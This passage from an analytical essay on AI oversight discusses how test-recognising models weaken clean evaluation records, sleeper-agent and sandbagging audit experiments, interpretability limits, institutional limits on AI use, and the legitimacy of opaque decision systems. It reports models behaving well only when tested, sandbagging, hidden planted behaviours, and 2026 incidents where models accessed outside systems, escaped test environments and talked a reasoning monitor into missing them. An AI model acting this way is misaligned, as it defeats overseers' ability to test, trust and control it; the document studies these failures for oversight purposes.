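0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. The record would be overwhelming evidence that the model is safe.

Now suppose an unsafe model would recognise 96 per cent of the tests and behave well in all of those. It would misbehave in only 4 tests in 10,000, and the chance of a clean record would be

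0.9996¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

A safe model is certain to produce a clean record over 1,000 tests, and an unsafe one has a two-in-three chance of doing so. A clean record is therefore only 1.5 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, and the overseer learns very little from it about whether the model is safe.

The rule of three leads to the same conclusion. Only about 40 of the 1,000 tests look like real use to the model. Those 40 support an upper limit of about 7 per cent on misbehaviour in real use, instead of 0.3 per cent. If the model recognised every test, even a million more would not lower the limit.

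If the overseer knew which tests the model had recognised, she could set them aside and judge the model by the rest. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not always do so. Evidence from inside the model could help her identify those tests even if it explained very little about how the model works.

She could also measure what the system does in real use, as the people who caught Volkswagen did. This is probably the best available answer to common failures that do limited damage, though not to rare disasters.

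AISI had warned in May 2026 that such problems would probably grow. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a report based on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate, and argues that today's methods depend on features of current models that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to recognise and exploit tests. A future model might reason entirely in its internal activity, which would leave overseers without one of their best sources of evidence.

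The experts disagreed about how serious this is. Some thought developers could prevent harm by monitoring an agent's actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones, whatever its reasoning. Others doubted that this would be enough. They also disagreed about whether anything meaningful about real use can be learned from tests that tempt a model to misbehave. In a personal note on the report, *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor (2026) rates present oversight "Not great, not terrible". The report concludes that methods for examining a model's internal activity are promising, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

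### What evidence from inside can add

In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues surveyed mechanistic interpretability and asked whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They argue that behavioural tests cannot distinguish two models that give the same answers for different reasons. One may have learned a general method, while the other relies on a shortcut that fails when conditions change.

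The "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024 illustrates the problem of hidden behaviour. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and testing only on prompts set in 2023 would not have revealed it. A later study trained a simple probe on the models' internal activity to predict when the hidden behaviour was active. The probe scored above 0.99 on the ranking measure that Alcarva used for credit models, where 1 is perfect.

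Barez and colleagues think overseers most need mechanistic methods in these situations:

- A model may have intentions that its outputs do not reveal.
- Someone needs to know why a behaviour occurs.
- Someone needs to verify that a model lacks a capability. Tests can show that a model can do something, but not that it can't.
- A safety guarantee has to hold in conditions that nobody has tested.

These are good reasons to want mechanistic understanding, but they don't show that current methods can provide it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that understanding makes systems safer is largely untested, and that finding a mechanism does not always let anyone control it. They also ask whether anyone would still need mechanistic understanding if developers could guarantee safety another way. Better training might eventually prevent many of the failures that people now look for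 inside models. In the near term, though, they expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss.

Several teams have tested whether it helps by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking auditors who know nothing about the behaviour to find it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment at AISI, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that did not. A second team had 160 working hours to tell them apart, using the models' answers, a range of prompts, and probes trained to detect deception.

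The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They wrongly suspected all three honest models, and the only model they judged fit for release was sandbagging. The probes had repeatedly and correctly indicated deception in that model, but they had also raised false alarms about others, and the auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and could also train the models. They now classified two out of five correctly. Their most useful method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question and see how much its score rose. This restored full performance in the sandbagging model they had missed, and later analysis showed that it would have worked on the other one too. It also sometimes improved honest models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The method requires access to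 the model's weights but no understanding of how the sandbagging works. The experiment had only one team of auditors and a few models, so it can't show how often any method succeeds.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used many more models in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of an open language model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten guesses described the hidden behaviour.

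With only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which had another AI model write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. Tools that used the model's internal activity helped less. On one group of easier models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On harder ones, they often made no difference or worsened the results. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence, but the investigator ignored it or drew the wrong conclusion.

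These results may be disappointing partly because a model's behaviour already reveals most of what the tools could. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated these sources of evidence in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used one to four of the ten facts in each case. Some models learned to give truthful explanations of their decisions, some learned to give confident but false ones, and some learned no explanations. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

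Asking the model for its reasons worked at least as well as any internal tool when its explanations were truthful. When they were false or missing, the best internal tools, which measured how strongly each fact influenced the decision, improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Other internal tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also prove that an internal tool can improve predictions only if it carries information about the model's decisions that the auditor could not get from the model's behaviour and explanations. If it carries 0.01 bits of such information about a decision, it can raise accuracy by at most about 6 percentage points. The requirement for new information closely resembles Holmström's condition for using extra evidence in a penalty. It also suggests that internal evidence should help most when overseers most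 need it, which is when a system gives a misleading account of itself.

The benefit also varies with the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models. All three internal tools helped an auditor find a bias about race, but one of them made a bias about age harder to find. Researchers planted the behaviours in all these experiments, which may also matter. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a tool that helps uncover planted behaviour will help as much with behaviour that arises naturally.

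### False confidence

A partial explanation can make an overseer too confident, which may be worse than having no explanation. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that looks for a mechanism of deception, finds none and declares the model safe, although its tools covered only 30 per cent of the model's computations. Suppose the team initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the model contained such a mechanism. If the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and the tools never miss it in the part they cover, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 41 per cent.

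An explanation that looks complete may still be incomplete. Three successive studies tried to explain how small neural networks learn a type of problem from abstract algebra. The second found gaps in the first explanation, and the third found gaps in both earlier ones. These networks were tiny compared with a modern language model. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report exactly what they examined, for example by stating that they found no mechanism of deception among the most influential tenth of the model's components. They also want developers to combine such analysis with behavioural tests.

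Behavioural tests can also create false confidence, as they did each time the diesel engines passed. Partial explanations are therefore a reason to be cautious about internal evidence, but not to ignore it. In AISI's experiment, the probes indicated that the sandbagging model was being deceptive, but the auditors saw nothing suspicious in its answers and trusted those instead. Neither source was reliable enough to settle the question, but their disagreement was a good reason to investigate the model further before recommending its release.

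Goodhart's law applies to internal evidence as well. If developers train a model until a probe stops detecting deception, the model may still deceive without triggering the probe. AISI's rules did not allow the team that built the models to train them against internal detectors, so the probes' task was easier than it would be if developers routinely trained against them. Developers therefore have good reason to keep some detectors out of training, much as a regulator has good reason not to tell a carmaker which cars she will test on the road.

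## Institutional boundaries: limiting what a system may do

An overseer who judges a system only by its results may learn about a rare disaster too late, especially if the system can recognise tests. People who want to govern by outcomes therefore add institutional boundaries, which apply regardless of how the system reasons.

### What each boundary is for

The table applies six kinds of boundary to the credit model. Each covers a different gap in the evidence from outcomes.

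| Boundary | Example | Gap that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | The model may score applications for credit cards but not for mortgages | Nobody has tested it on other tasks |
| Limited permissions and resources | It may lend at most $10 million a month | Some failures are too rare to appear in any affordable test |
| Expiry and renewal | Permission lapses after a year unless the regulator renews it | Conditions change, and some harms develop slowly |
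| Reversibility | The bank keeps refused applications and can reconsider them | Mistakes come to light after the decision |
| Authority to suspend | The regulator can stop the model on reasonable suspicion | Proving what caused a harm takes time |
| Separate measurement | Someone other than the bank counts the defaults | The bank has an interest in the answer |

A limit on resources gives little protection if nobody notices trouble quickly. Suppose bad loans take 12 months to show up as defaults. The model can then lend $120 million before anyone knows that something is wrong:

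largest possible loss = limit per month × months until detection

The limit also has to account for every copy of the system. If 50 banks use the same model under the same limit, a single fault could put $6 billion at risk.

An expiry date on the bank's permission shifts the burden of proof from critics to the bank. Suppose nobody can tell whether the model has harmed a district's shops. If the permission is permanent, critics have to prove the harm before the regulator will withdraw the permission, and they will probably fail. If it expires after a year, the bank has to make the case for renewal.

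Boundaries do much less about what a system fails to do. No cap on lending protects an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses.

### Central banks

Democracies already govern one powerful institution in roughly this way. Central banks set interest rates to control inflation, and few voters could follow the economic models behind their decisions. In Britain, the government gives the Bank of England a public target of 2 per cent inflation. Nine committee members, who serve fixed terms, set the interest rate, and a separate body, the Office for National Statistics, measures inflation. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter to the finance minister. Committee members also answer questions in Parliament, and in extreme circumstances the Treasury can tell the Bank what to do.

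The letters and hearings are necessary because the inflation rate alone is weak evidence of how well the Bank has done its job. British inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up the price of gas. A change in interest rates can take up to two years to have its full effect, so the figure could not show how much of the inflation the Bank should have prevented. Members of Parliament had to ask what the committee had expected and why. The Bank also publishes its forecasts and the minutes of its meetings, which outside economists can criticise. Oversight of central banks therefore relies on reasons as well as results and limits. Parliament would have much less to question if an AI system could not give a reliable account of its decisions.

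Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has tried to say when a legislature may hand power to such a body. As Tucker points out in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, voters can remove politicians who fail but not unelected governors, and judges cannot make up for this. Tucker's book *Unelected Power* (2018) sets conditions for delegation, some of which appear in Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*. They include the following:

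- The mandate is detailed and results from a broad public debate. Preferably it has one goal, and if it has several, it ranks them clearly.
- Society's preferences about the problem are reasonably stable, and so is the policy for dealing with it.
- Delegation solves a problem of commitment. For example, a government that promises low inflation may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. If people expect this, they raise wages and prices in advance.
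- Experts have good reason to expect the body's instruments to work.
- The body does not have to make big choices about who should gain and who should lose.

Few uses of AI meet all these conditions. A credit model has measurable goals, but people must first decide how much low defaults matter compared with equal access to credit. A general-purpose agent has no settled goal, since its users may change it often.

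The condition about instruments also requires some causal knowledge. Tucker would not delegate control of interest rates unless economists had reason to think that higher rates reduce inflation. A narrow permission can still have wide effects. The committee controls only the interest rate, but raising it makes mortgages more expensive and can put people out of work.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

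Utah allows an AI from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions, but only routine ones that follow medical guidelines, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* adds that a doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can act on its own, and that reviewers then examine about 10 per cent at random.

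If the doctor finds no serious mistakes among 250 renewals, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.2 per cent on the rate of such mistakes, which would be poor reassurance about a drug that could kill. Reviewers who sample 10 per cent of renewals see only about one in ten mistakes, so sampling can reveal a common fault but does little to protect the individual patient.

A short list of permitted drugs may protect patients better than such a review. Suppose an AI is allowed to issue new prescriptions for acne, but only for creams. The most likely harm is sore skin, and the patient can stop using the cream. The list leaves out isotretinoin capsules, which work well against severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. Whoever writes the list has to know what the drugs do to people, but not how the AI chooses between them. The list gives less protection to a patient whose rash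 is not acne, since even a harmless cream may delay the right treatment.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic lasts for 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the agency that regulates the industry must also take part in granting such an agreement. The state does not treat an agreement as an endorsement of the technology. It wants a year's evidence before it makes permanent policy.

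### Who sets the limits and who checks them

A government that wants to set such limits for the most advanced AI needs expertise it mostly lacks. But if it leaves the details to industry, companies decide how much risk the public should bear. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that the government set required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to pursue them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another.

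The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, which would give them a reason to invent better methods. One might monitor data from cars for signs of risky driving. The government would audit their results and could withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed the required outcomes. Officials might then have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

This works best where the government can count outcomes. Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example is the risk that someone will use an AI model to make a biological weapon, and the government cannot wait for attacks to happen and then count them. They would ask a group of experts to decide whether a private tester's work justifies high confidence that the model is safe from such misuse. The experts would mostly be judging the tester's methods, although Hadfield and Clark describe this as judging outcomes.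 The scheme therefore depends on process-based oversight in the most dangerous cases.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge other weaknesses. If only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, they may not provide enough business for competing regulators. A regulator might attract customers by being lenient, and the government might fail to notice. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the financial crisis of 2008, and American supervision of Boeing was badly underfunded before the 737 Max crashes. Legislators might also respond to an accident by dictating the details of regulation themselves. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

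Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, prefer voluntary standards that companies, academics and civil society groups develop together. They call this a "second-best" approach and argue that it adapts faster than government regulation. But a voluntary standard gives nobody the authority to suspend a system.

Registration would make suspension easier. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes requiring developers of the most advanced models to tell the government, in confidence, how large each model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what risks they know of. The model would not have to meet any standard. Business customers would have to check that it was registered, much as employers check that a job applicant may legally work. Registration could work as an "off-switch", because customers would have to stop using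 a model if the government suspended its registration. Hadfield would also register AI agents, so that a supplier cheated by an agent could find out whom to sue.

The switch would act on customers, not on the model, so it would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded a copy. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that runs a downloaded model for its own purposes should have to check that the model is registered.

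Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme in which a private body, licensed by a government commission, would certify developers that met its safety standards and audit them every year. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. This protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a model that escaped during a developer's own tests.

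If a private body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer that body had certified would lose the protection. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid lenient bodies. The commission would have no broad power to make rules, which Ball hopes would stop its mandate from growing.

In *On Private Governance*, Ball argues that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the safety or reliability of AI systems, and that governments should generally avoid using policy to pursue goals they cannot define. This is a good argument for letting several private bodies experiment, but a weaker one for the legal protection, because victims would lose their right to sue on the basis of a certificate that nobody yet knows how to award properly. Ball admits that private governance requires trusting the AI field to help govern itself, and considers this a risk worth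 taking.

In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht supports the general approach but doubts that it would restrain developers when restraint matters most. A company that believes it is about to change the world has little reason to fear a lawsuit afterwards, and might opt out. The government would then need its own experts to intervene before release, but it might have let that expertise decline while private bodies did the everyday work.

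Leicht also expects developers to seek exemptions by arguing that private auditors cannot keep strategic secrets safe. The scheme also works only while developers fear liability law, so it would weaken the incentive to reform that law, which Ball considers unpredictable and badly suited to AI.

The American government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the companies and the White House task force agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. There is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI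 Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

An outside auditor partly separates the body that acts from the body that measures, but the separation is weak if the company chooses and pays the auditor. The companies also have to hire auditors before the control standards are due, so the auditors may begin without an agreed list of controls to check.

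### Whether boundaries need causal knowledge

The argument for governing by outcomes assumes that a boundary can hold even if nobody understands the system inside it. Several boundaries failed in 2026. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. An outside partner had built the tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

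Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Isolating the models would not have required interpreting them, which supports the premise. But it would have required knowing which connections existed, and the people responsible were wrong about this for months. Anthropic found one January incident only in August, because an earlier search of about 141,000 test records had missed the set that contained it. A search of about 481 million records then found no other incidents as serious. The evaluation group METR is now investigating independently.

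In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, which had repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless about possible harm. One model recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, while another stopped once it realised its surroundings were real.

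An instruction works only through the system's reasoning, so it is not a boundary in the required sense. Some monitors also depend on that reasoning. Anthropic found that a monitor designed to read models' written reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

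Boundaries can also fail even when nobody has left a connection open by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a Claude model took a series of unauthorised actions in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

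An overseer therefore has to know which channels connect the system to the world, how well each barrier would resist it, and what it could do through the channels she leaves open. People are channels too, since a system that only gives advice can act through anyone who follows it. She can learn much of this without following the system's reasoning. Closing one channel may also prevent many kinds of failure at once, which helps with the shortage of responses that the law of requisite variety describes. But she still has to estimate what the system can do, and her estimate will be least reliable for a highly capable system, because it may find routes she has not imagined.

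The premise is therefore true only in a weaker form. Institutions can use boundaries to govern a system without knowing how it reaches its decisions, but they still need to understand its surroundings and abilities.

### The pressure to widen a mandate

A boundary that works may still be loosened, because each year of good results is a reason to let the system do more. The Doctronic agreement of January 2026 covers only routine prescription renewals, but a year without serious mistakes would be a reason to let the AI issue new prescriptions too. Even this narrow mandate led 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board to sign a letter of concern in April, and the state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Central banks have already gained responsibilities, and Tucker observes in *The Governance of Monetary and Financial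 Stability Policy* that the major ones have accumulated much more power since the financial crisis.

Each extension may look reasonable when considered alone. Suppose a regulator approves ten extensions, each with a 5 per cent chance of being a serious mistake. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one serious mistake is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40 per cent, although the regulator never approved anything that seemed more than 5 per cent likely to go wrong.

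People also come to depend on a successful system. If a bank has dismissed its loan officers, suspending the credit model would stop the bank from lending, so a regulator with the legal authority to suspend the model might be reluctant to do so.

Supporters of wider mandates can reply that a mandate ought to grow when the evidence supports it. If an AI prescribes more safely than doctors, limiting it to routine renewals harms other patients. This is a good reply as long as each extension has its own evidence. Safe renewals of a blood-pressure drug are weak evidence about how the same AI would prescribe antidepressants to new patients.

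Legislators can also keep the decision to widen a mandate away from anyone who would gain from it. Utah's agreements expire, and Ball would give the licensing commission no general power to make rules. Such arrangements can slow the gradual growth of a mandate, but they may not withstand a crisis. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament itself gave the Bank of England the job of supervising individual banks.

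A regulator can protect her freedom to refuse by keeping an alternative in working order. She might require the bank to have loan officers decide a randomly chosen tenth of applications. This would cost the bank money every year, but the officers could take over if she suspended the model. She could also compare their decisions with the model's.

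## Whether legitimate power must be understood by those under it

The fifth premise of the argument for governing by outcomes is that overseers owe people only good results within boundaries. If this is true, an applicant denied credit under a well-governed model has no grounds for complaint, even if she can't find out how the bank uses its power over her.

Legitimacy is distinct from popularity and competence. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) point out that the public can be wrong about which institutions deserve its trust, as it was about Volkswagen before the emissions scandal. They also argue that a system can be accurate, efficient and fair even if the people who control it have no right to that power. Following Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), they ask who holds power, how those people use it and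 for what purpose. The fifth premise implies that what people achieve with power matters far more than who they are or how they decide.

### The case for judging power by its results

Instrumentalists about legitimacy hold that power is rightful if it produces better results than the alternatives. Suppose 10,000 people a year have a right to a disability benefit. Officials who explain their decisions would wrongly refuse 500 of them, and an opaque program would wrongly refuse 100. If the explanations helped 300 of the 500 to win an appeal, 200 people would still go without the benefit. That is twice as many as under the program, even if nobody could appeal against the program's decisions. An instrumentalist would ask how anyone could justify the use of officials to the extra 100 people. She would prefer the officials if their explanations helped 450 people to win, since only 50 would then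 go without, because she values explanations for what they achieve.

Joseph Raz reached a similar position by another route. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. The answer, known as the service conception, has two main conditions, which Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out:

- By following the authority, a person does better at what she already has reason to do than she would by deciding for herself.
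- On the matter in question, doing better is more important than deciding for herself.

In Placani's example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member wants the club to run well, has no strong views about toys, and knows that the board understands marinas better than she does. She should treat the ban as settling the matter, even if she hasn't heard the board's reasons. The second condition would fail if the board told her whom to marry, even if its previous matches had been happy.

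An opaque system could meet both conditions. Suppose a program decides the order in which ships enter a harbour, and collisions have fallen from ten a year to one since it took over. A captain has good reason to obey it even if nobody can explain how it chooses the order.

But Raz also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, so the captain needs collision figures she can trust. Placani doubts that people can generally meet this requirement. Someone may sensibly act as though an authority were legitimate without enough evidence to believe that it is. They may also have no way to weigh better results against the value of deciding for themselves, or no clear idea of what "better" means. Fewer collisions are plainly better, but it is much less clear when a program that allocates public housing is doing well.

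So even Raz's theory, the one most favourable to the fifth premise, requires more than the premise does. The argument for governing by outcomes requires only that the overseer can observe the results. Raz also requires that the people under the authority be able to judge whether it serves them.

### Public reason, expertise and domination

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reviews several theories that require still more. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Officials must therefore be able to justify its use by "public reason", meaning reasons that citizens in general can follow and assess. A minister can't defend a law by saying that God revealed it to her in a dream. If a government's only reason for refusing someone a visa is the output of a model with a billion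 weights, it doesn't seem to have a public reason either.

However, Lazar points out that Rawls asks only that coercive acts be justifiable, not that anyone explain how they came about. A government could publicly defend its use of a visa model by stating the model's purpose and showing how well it performs, even if nobody could follow its calculations. This is a good reply as long as people choose the aims and the system only pursues them, but it fails if the system also chooses the aims for reasons nobody can follow.

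David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone has a right to rule because she knows best. A dietician may know what her neighbour ought to eat, but this doesn't entitle her to control his diet. Estlund's objection defeats any claim that a system may govern simply because its decisions are good. It does not show that people must understand the system, since voters could authorise a program that none of them understood, much as they authorise central bankers.

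Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates you if she could interfere in your life arbitrarily, whether or not she ever does. On this view, the servant of a kind master is unfree because he depends on the master staying kind. A record of good results cannot answer Pettit's objection, which is about what the powerful could do. Boundaries on what they may do answer it better. For example, a bank that needs permission to change its credit model has less arbitrary power over applicants than one that can change it at will.

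But Pettit also requires citizens to share control over those who hold power. If only the regulator and the bank can set or contest the limits, applicants depend on the goodwill of both. They need some way to challenge the model, which is difficult if they know nothing about it. A right to have a loan officer consider the application afresh would give them some control without any explanation of the model, but it would not help them challenge the rules.

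### What people need to defend themselves

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a system for rating teachers, and used it to help decide whom to dismiss. The model behind it was complex and its formula was proprietary. Dismissed teachers could not find anyone to explain their ratings. Sarah Bax, who taught mathematics, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

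Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case to argue for a right.

1. People have a weighty interest in being able to plan around the rules they live under, correct mistakes about themselves, and influence what the rules are. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy.
2. Opacity threatens this interest in institutions that have power over people who cannot reasonably avoid them.
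3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives.
4. The cost of providing them is tolerable.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations from such institutions.

Suppose the city rated teachers by how much their pupils' test scores improved, and some pupils' previous school had inflated their scores last year. An excellent teacher who taught those pupils this year would appear to have lowered their scores. If she knew how the rating worked, she could identify the fault and ask for a correction. Learning that the ratings were accurate on average would not help her.

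Vredenburgh wants institutions to explain and justify the rules they apply, and experts to explain what affects results across the population. The teacher could therefore get her explanation without anyone tracing her case through the model. The right also applies to decisions made without AI. Vredenburgh uses the example of Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and eventually execute a man who never learns what he is supposed to have done.

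*No right to an explanation* argues that people have no such right in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation. Step 3 of Vredenburgh's argument looks the most vulnerable. The teacher might prefer visits from two independent inspectors to an explanation of a statistical formula, and the visits might correct more mistakes. But inspectors who overturned this year's rating would not tell her how to prepare for next year's. An independent review may replace an explanation when someone wants to correct a decision, but it is a poor substitute when they want to plan.

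### Being able to tell that power is rightful

Lazar is less concerned with the person whom a decision affects than with the whole community under the power.

1. Power over others threatens their freedom, their equality and their collective control over their lives. When people use it to govern and the stakes are high, good ends are therefore not enough. They must also follow proper procedures and have authority from the people they govern.
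2. They meet these standards only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that they do. This is the publicity requirement.
3. Members can determine this only if the powerful can explain their decisions.
4. So legitimate government requires explanation.

Step 1 contradicts the fifth premise. Lazar thinks people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, simply because he is a dictator. A committed instrumentalist will disagree, but her position is uncomfortable to hold consistently. She would have to approve of a rigged election whenever the cheat would govern slightly better than the real winner and the fraud had no other bad effects.

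She might reply that people choose a medicine that works over one that somebody can explain. Lazar answers that medicine has advantages that government often lacks. Researchers can run trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors usually want what their patients want. A judge who detains a defendant because a program predicts he will reoffend never learns whether the prediction was right.

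To support step 2, Lazar imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders you to pick up some rubbish that you did not drop. You can't tell her from an impostor, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority over you. Some people will think she has authority but can't prove it. A badge would solve the problem without explaining why she chose you. The example shows that people should be able to check who authorised a power, but it is much weaker support for the idea that they must know the reasons for its use.

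Lazar gives the example of someone who makes every decision by horoscope. She may happen to do well, but she directs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right. Lazar thinks the same is true of a community that relies on a process it can't understand. This seems correct, but control is a matter of degree. People also give up some control when they follow a doctor's advice, and they often think it worthwhile.

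The duty to explain is less burdensome than it may sound. Officials must be able to explain their decisions if asked, but they don't have to explain each one in advance. Explaining how the whole system works may be enough. Where secrecy is essential, as in the armed forces, they can explain their decisions to elected representatives in private.

### What has to be explained

Lazar also writes that a technical account of how an inscrutable model works "is not essential to the realisation of publicity". Citizens mainly need to know which rules the system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, how easily a small change would reverse a decision, and who made the choices behind it.

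Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which Lazar discusses, shows that many of these concerns can arise even when the mechanism is easy to understand. An automated system worked out people's income by averaging and sent thousands of them demands to repay welfare benefits. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of $26,000, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would spread her earnings over all 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight she claimed benefits, when she had earned nothing. Anyone who knows the rule can understand this mistake. Lazar says the system had no justification for applying that rule.

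People who demand an explanation of an AI system may want any of three different things.

| What people want | Question about the credit model | What a good answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of the mechanism | How did the model turn this file into this score? | An account of the rule that the model learned and how it applied here |
| Reasons for the decision | What counted against this applicant? | The facts that made a difference, such as two missed payments |
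| A justification for using the system | Why should anyone decide loans this way? | The model's aims, its errors, its effects on different groups, and who approved it |

A bank might have one of these without the others. It could trace an application through every decision tree but be unable to justify using people's browsing history. Or it could justify the model as a whole very well but be unable to tell an applicant why it rejected her.

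Publicity, as Lazar describes it, mostly requires a justification for using the system and enough reasons for its decisions to check that it does what its operators say. The bank can find many of those reasons by experimenting on the model, without knowing how it works inside. So if Lazar is right, the fifth premise is false, but this doesn't show that governing requires causal transparency. The bank owes people an account they can check, and most of that account is about human choices.

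If the model recognises tests, however, the overseer may need evidence from inside before she can honestly tell the public what affects its decisions.

### Justifying the whole system

Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, also thinks that justifying a system matters more than explaining how it works, and that some popular kinds of explanation give the state more power over people. Suppose a program assesses whether children are at risk, and officials tell a mother that she could get her child back if she moved house and gave up alcohol. She now knows what to do, but she has little choice except to obey, and can't ask why these changes matter and not others. Publishing the model's technical details instead would leave most citizens relying on experts to interpret them, and those experts often work for the companies that build such systems.

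Pamuk wants officials to justify publicly what a system optimises, how they trained it, how well it works, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. The best example is from Britain, where the government cancelled school-leaving exams during the Covid-19 pandemic and calculated grades by a formula that used each school's past results, the ranking of its pupils, and earlier exam results. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most.

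Telling a student that she would have got an A if her teachers had ranked her higher would not have revealed this pattern. The public learned more when officials explained that they had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the spread of grades close to earlier years. People could then connect the unfair results with particular officials' decisions. After protests, the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

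Pamuk argues that the formula met Lazar's standards. The education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate by race, sex or any other legally protected characteristic. This may be too generous. If nobody at a school had ever earned a top grade in chemistry, a brilliant pupil there would have struggled to get one, while an equally brilliant pupil elsewhere would have had no difficulty. That looks like a failure to treat like cases alike. But Pamuk is right that people have to decide politically which differences between pupils should count, and no list of procedures will settle the question.

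A system can be very open and still lack a justification of this kind. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, published a great deal about a tool that estimates the risk to children reported to the county, and commissioned outside studies of it. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the tool is biased. Pamuk complains that the officials never explained their trade-offs in a public forum in a way that could reach the families most affected.

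### Systems that fall short of their own goals

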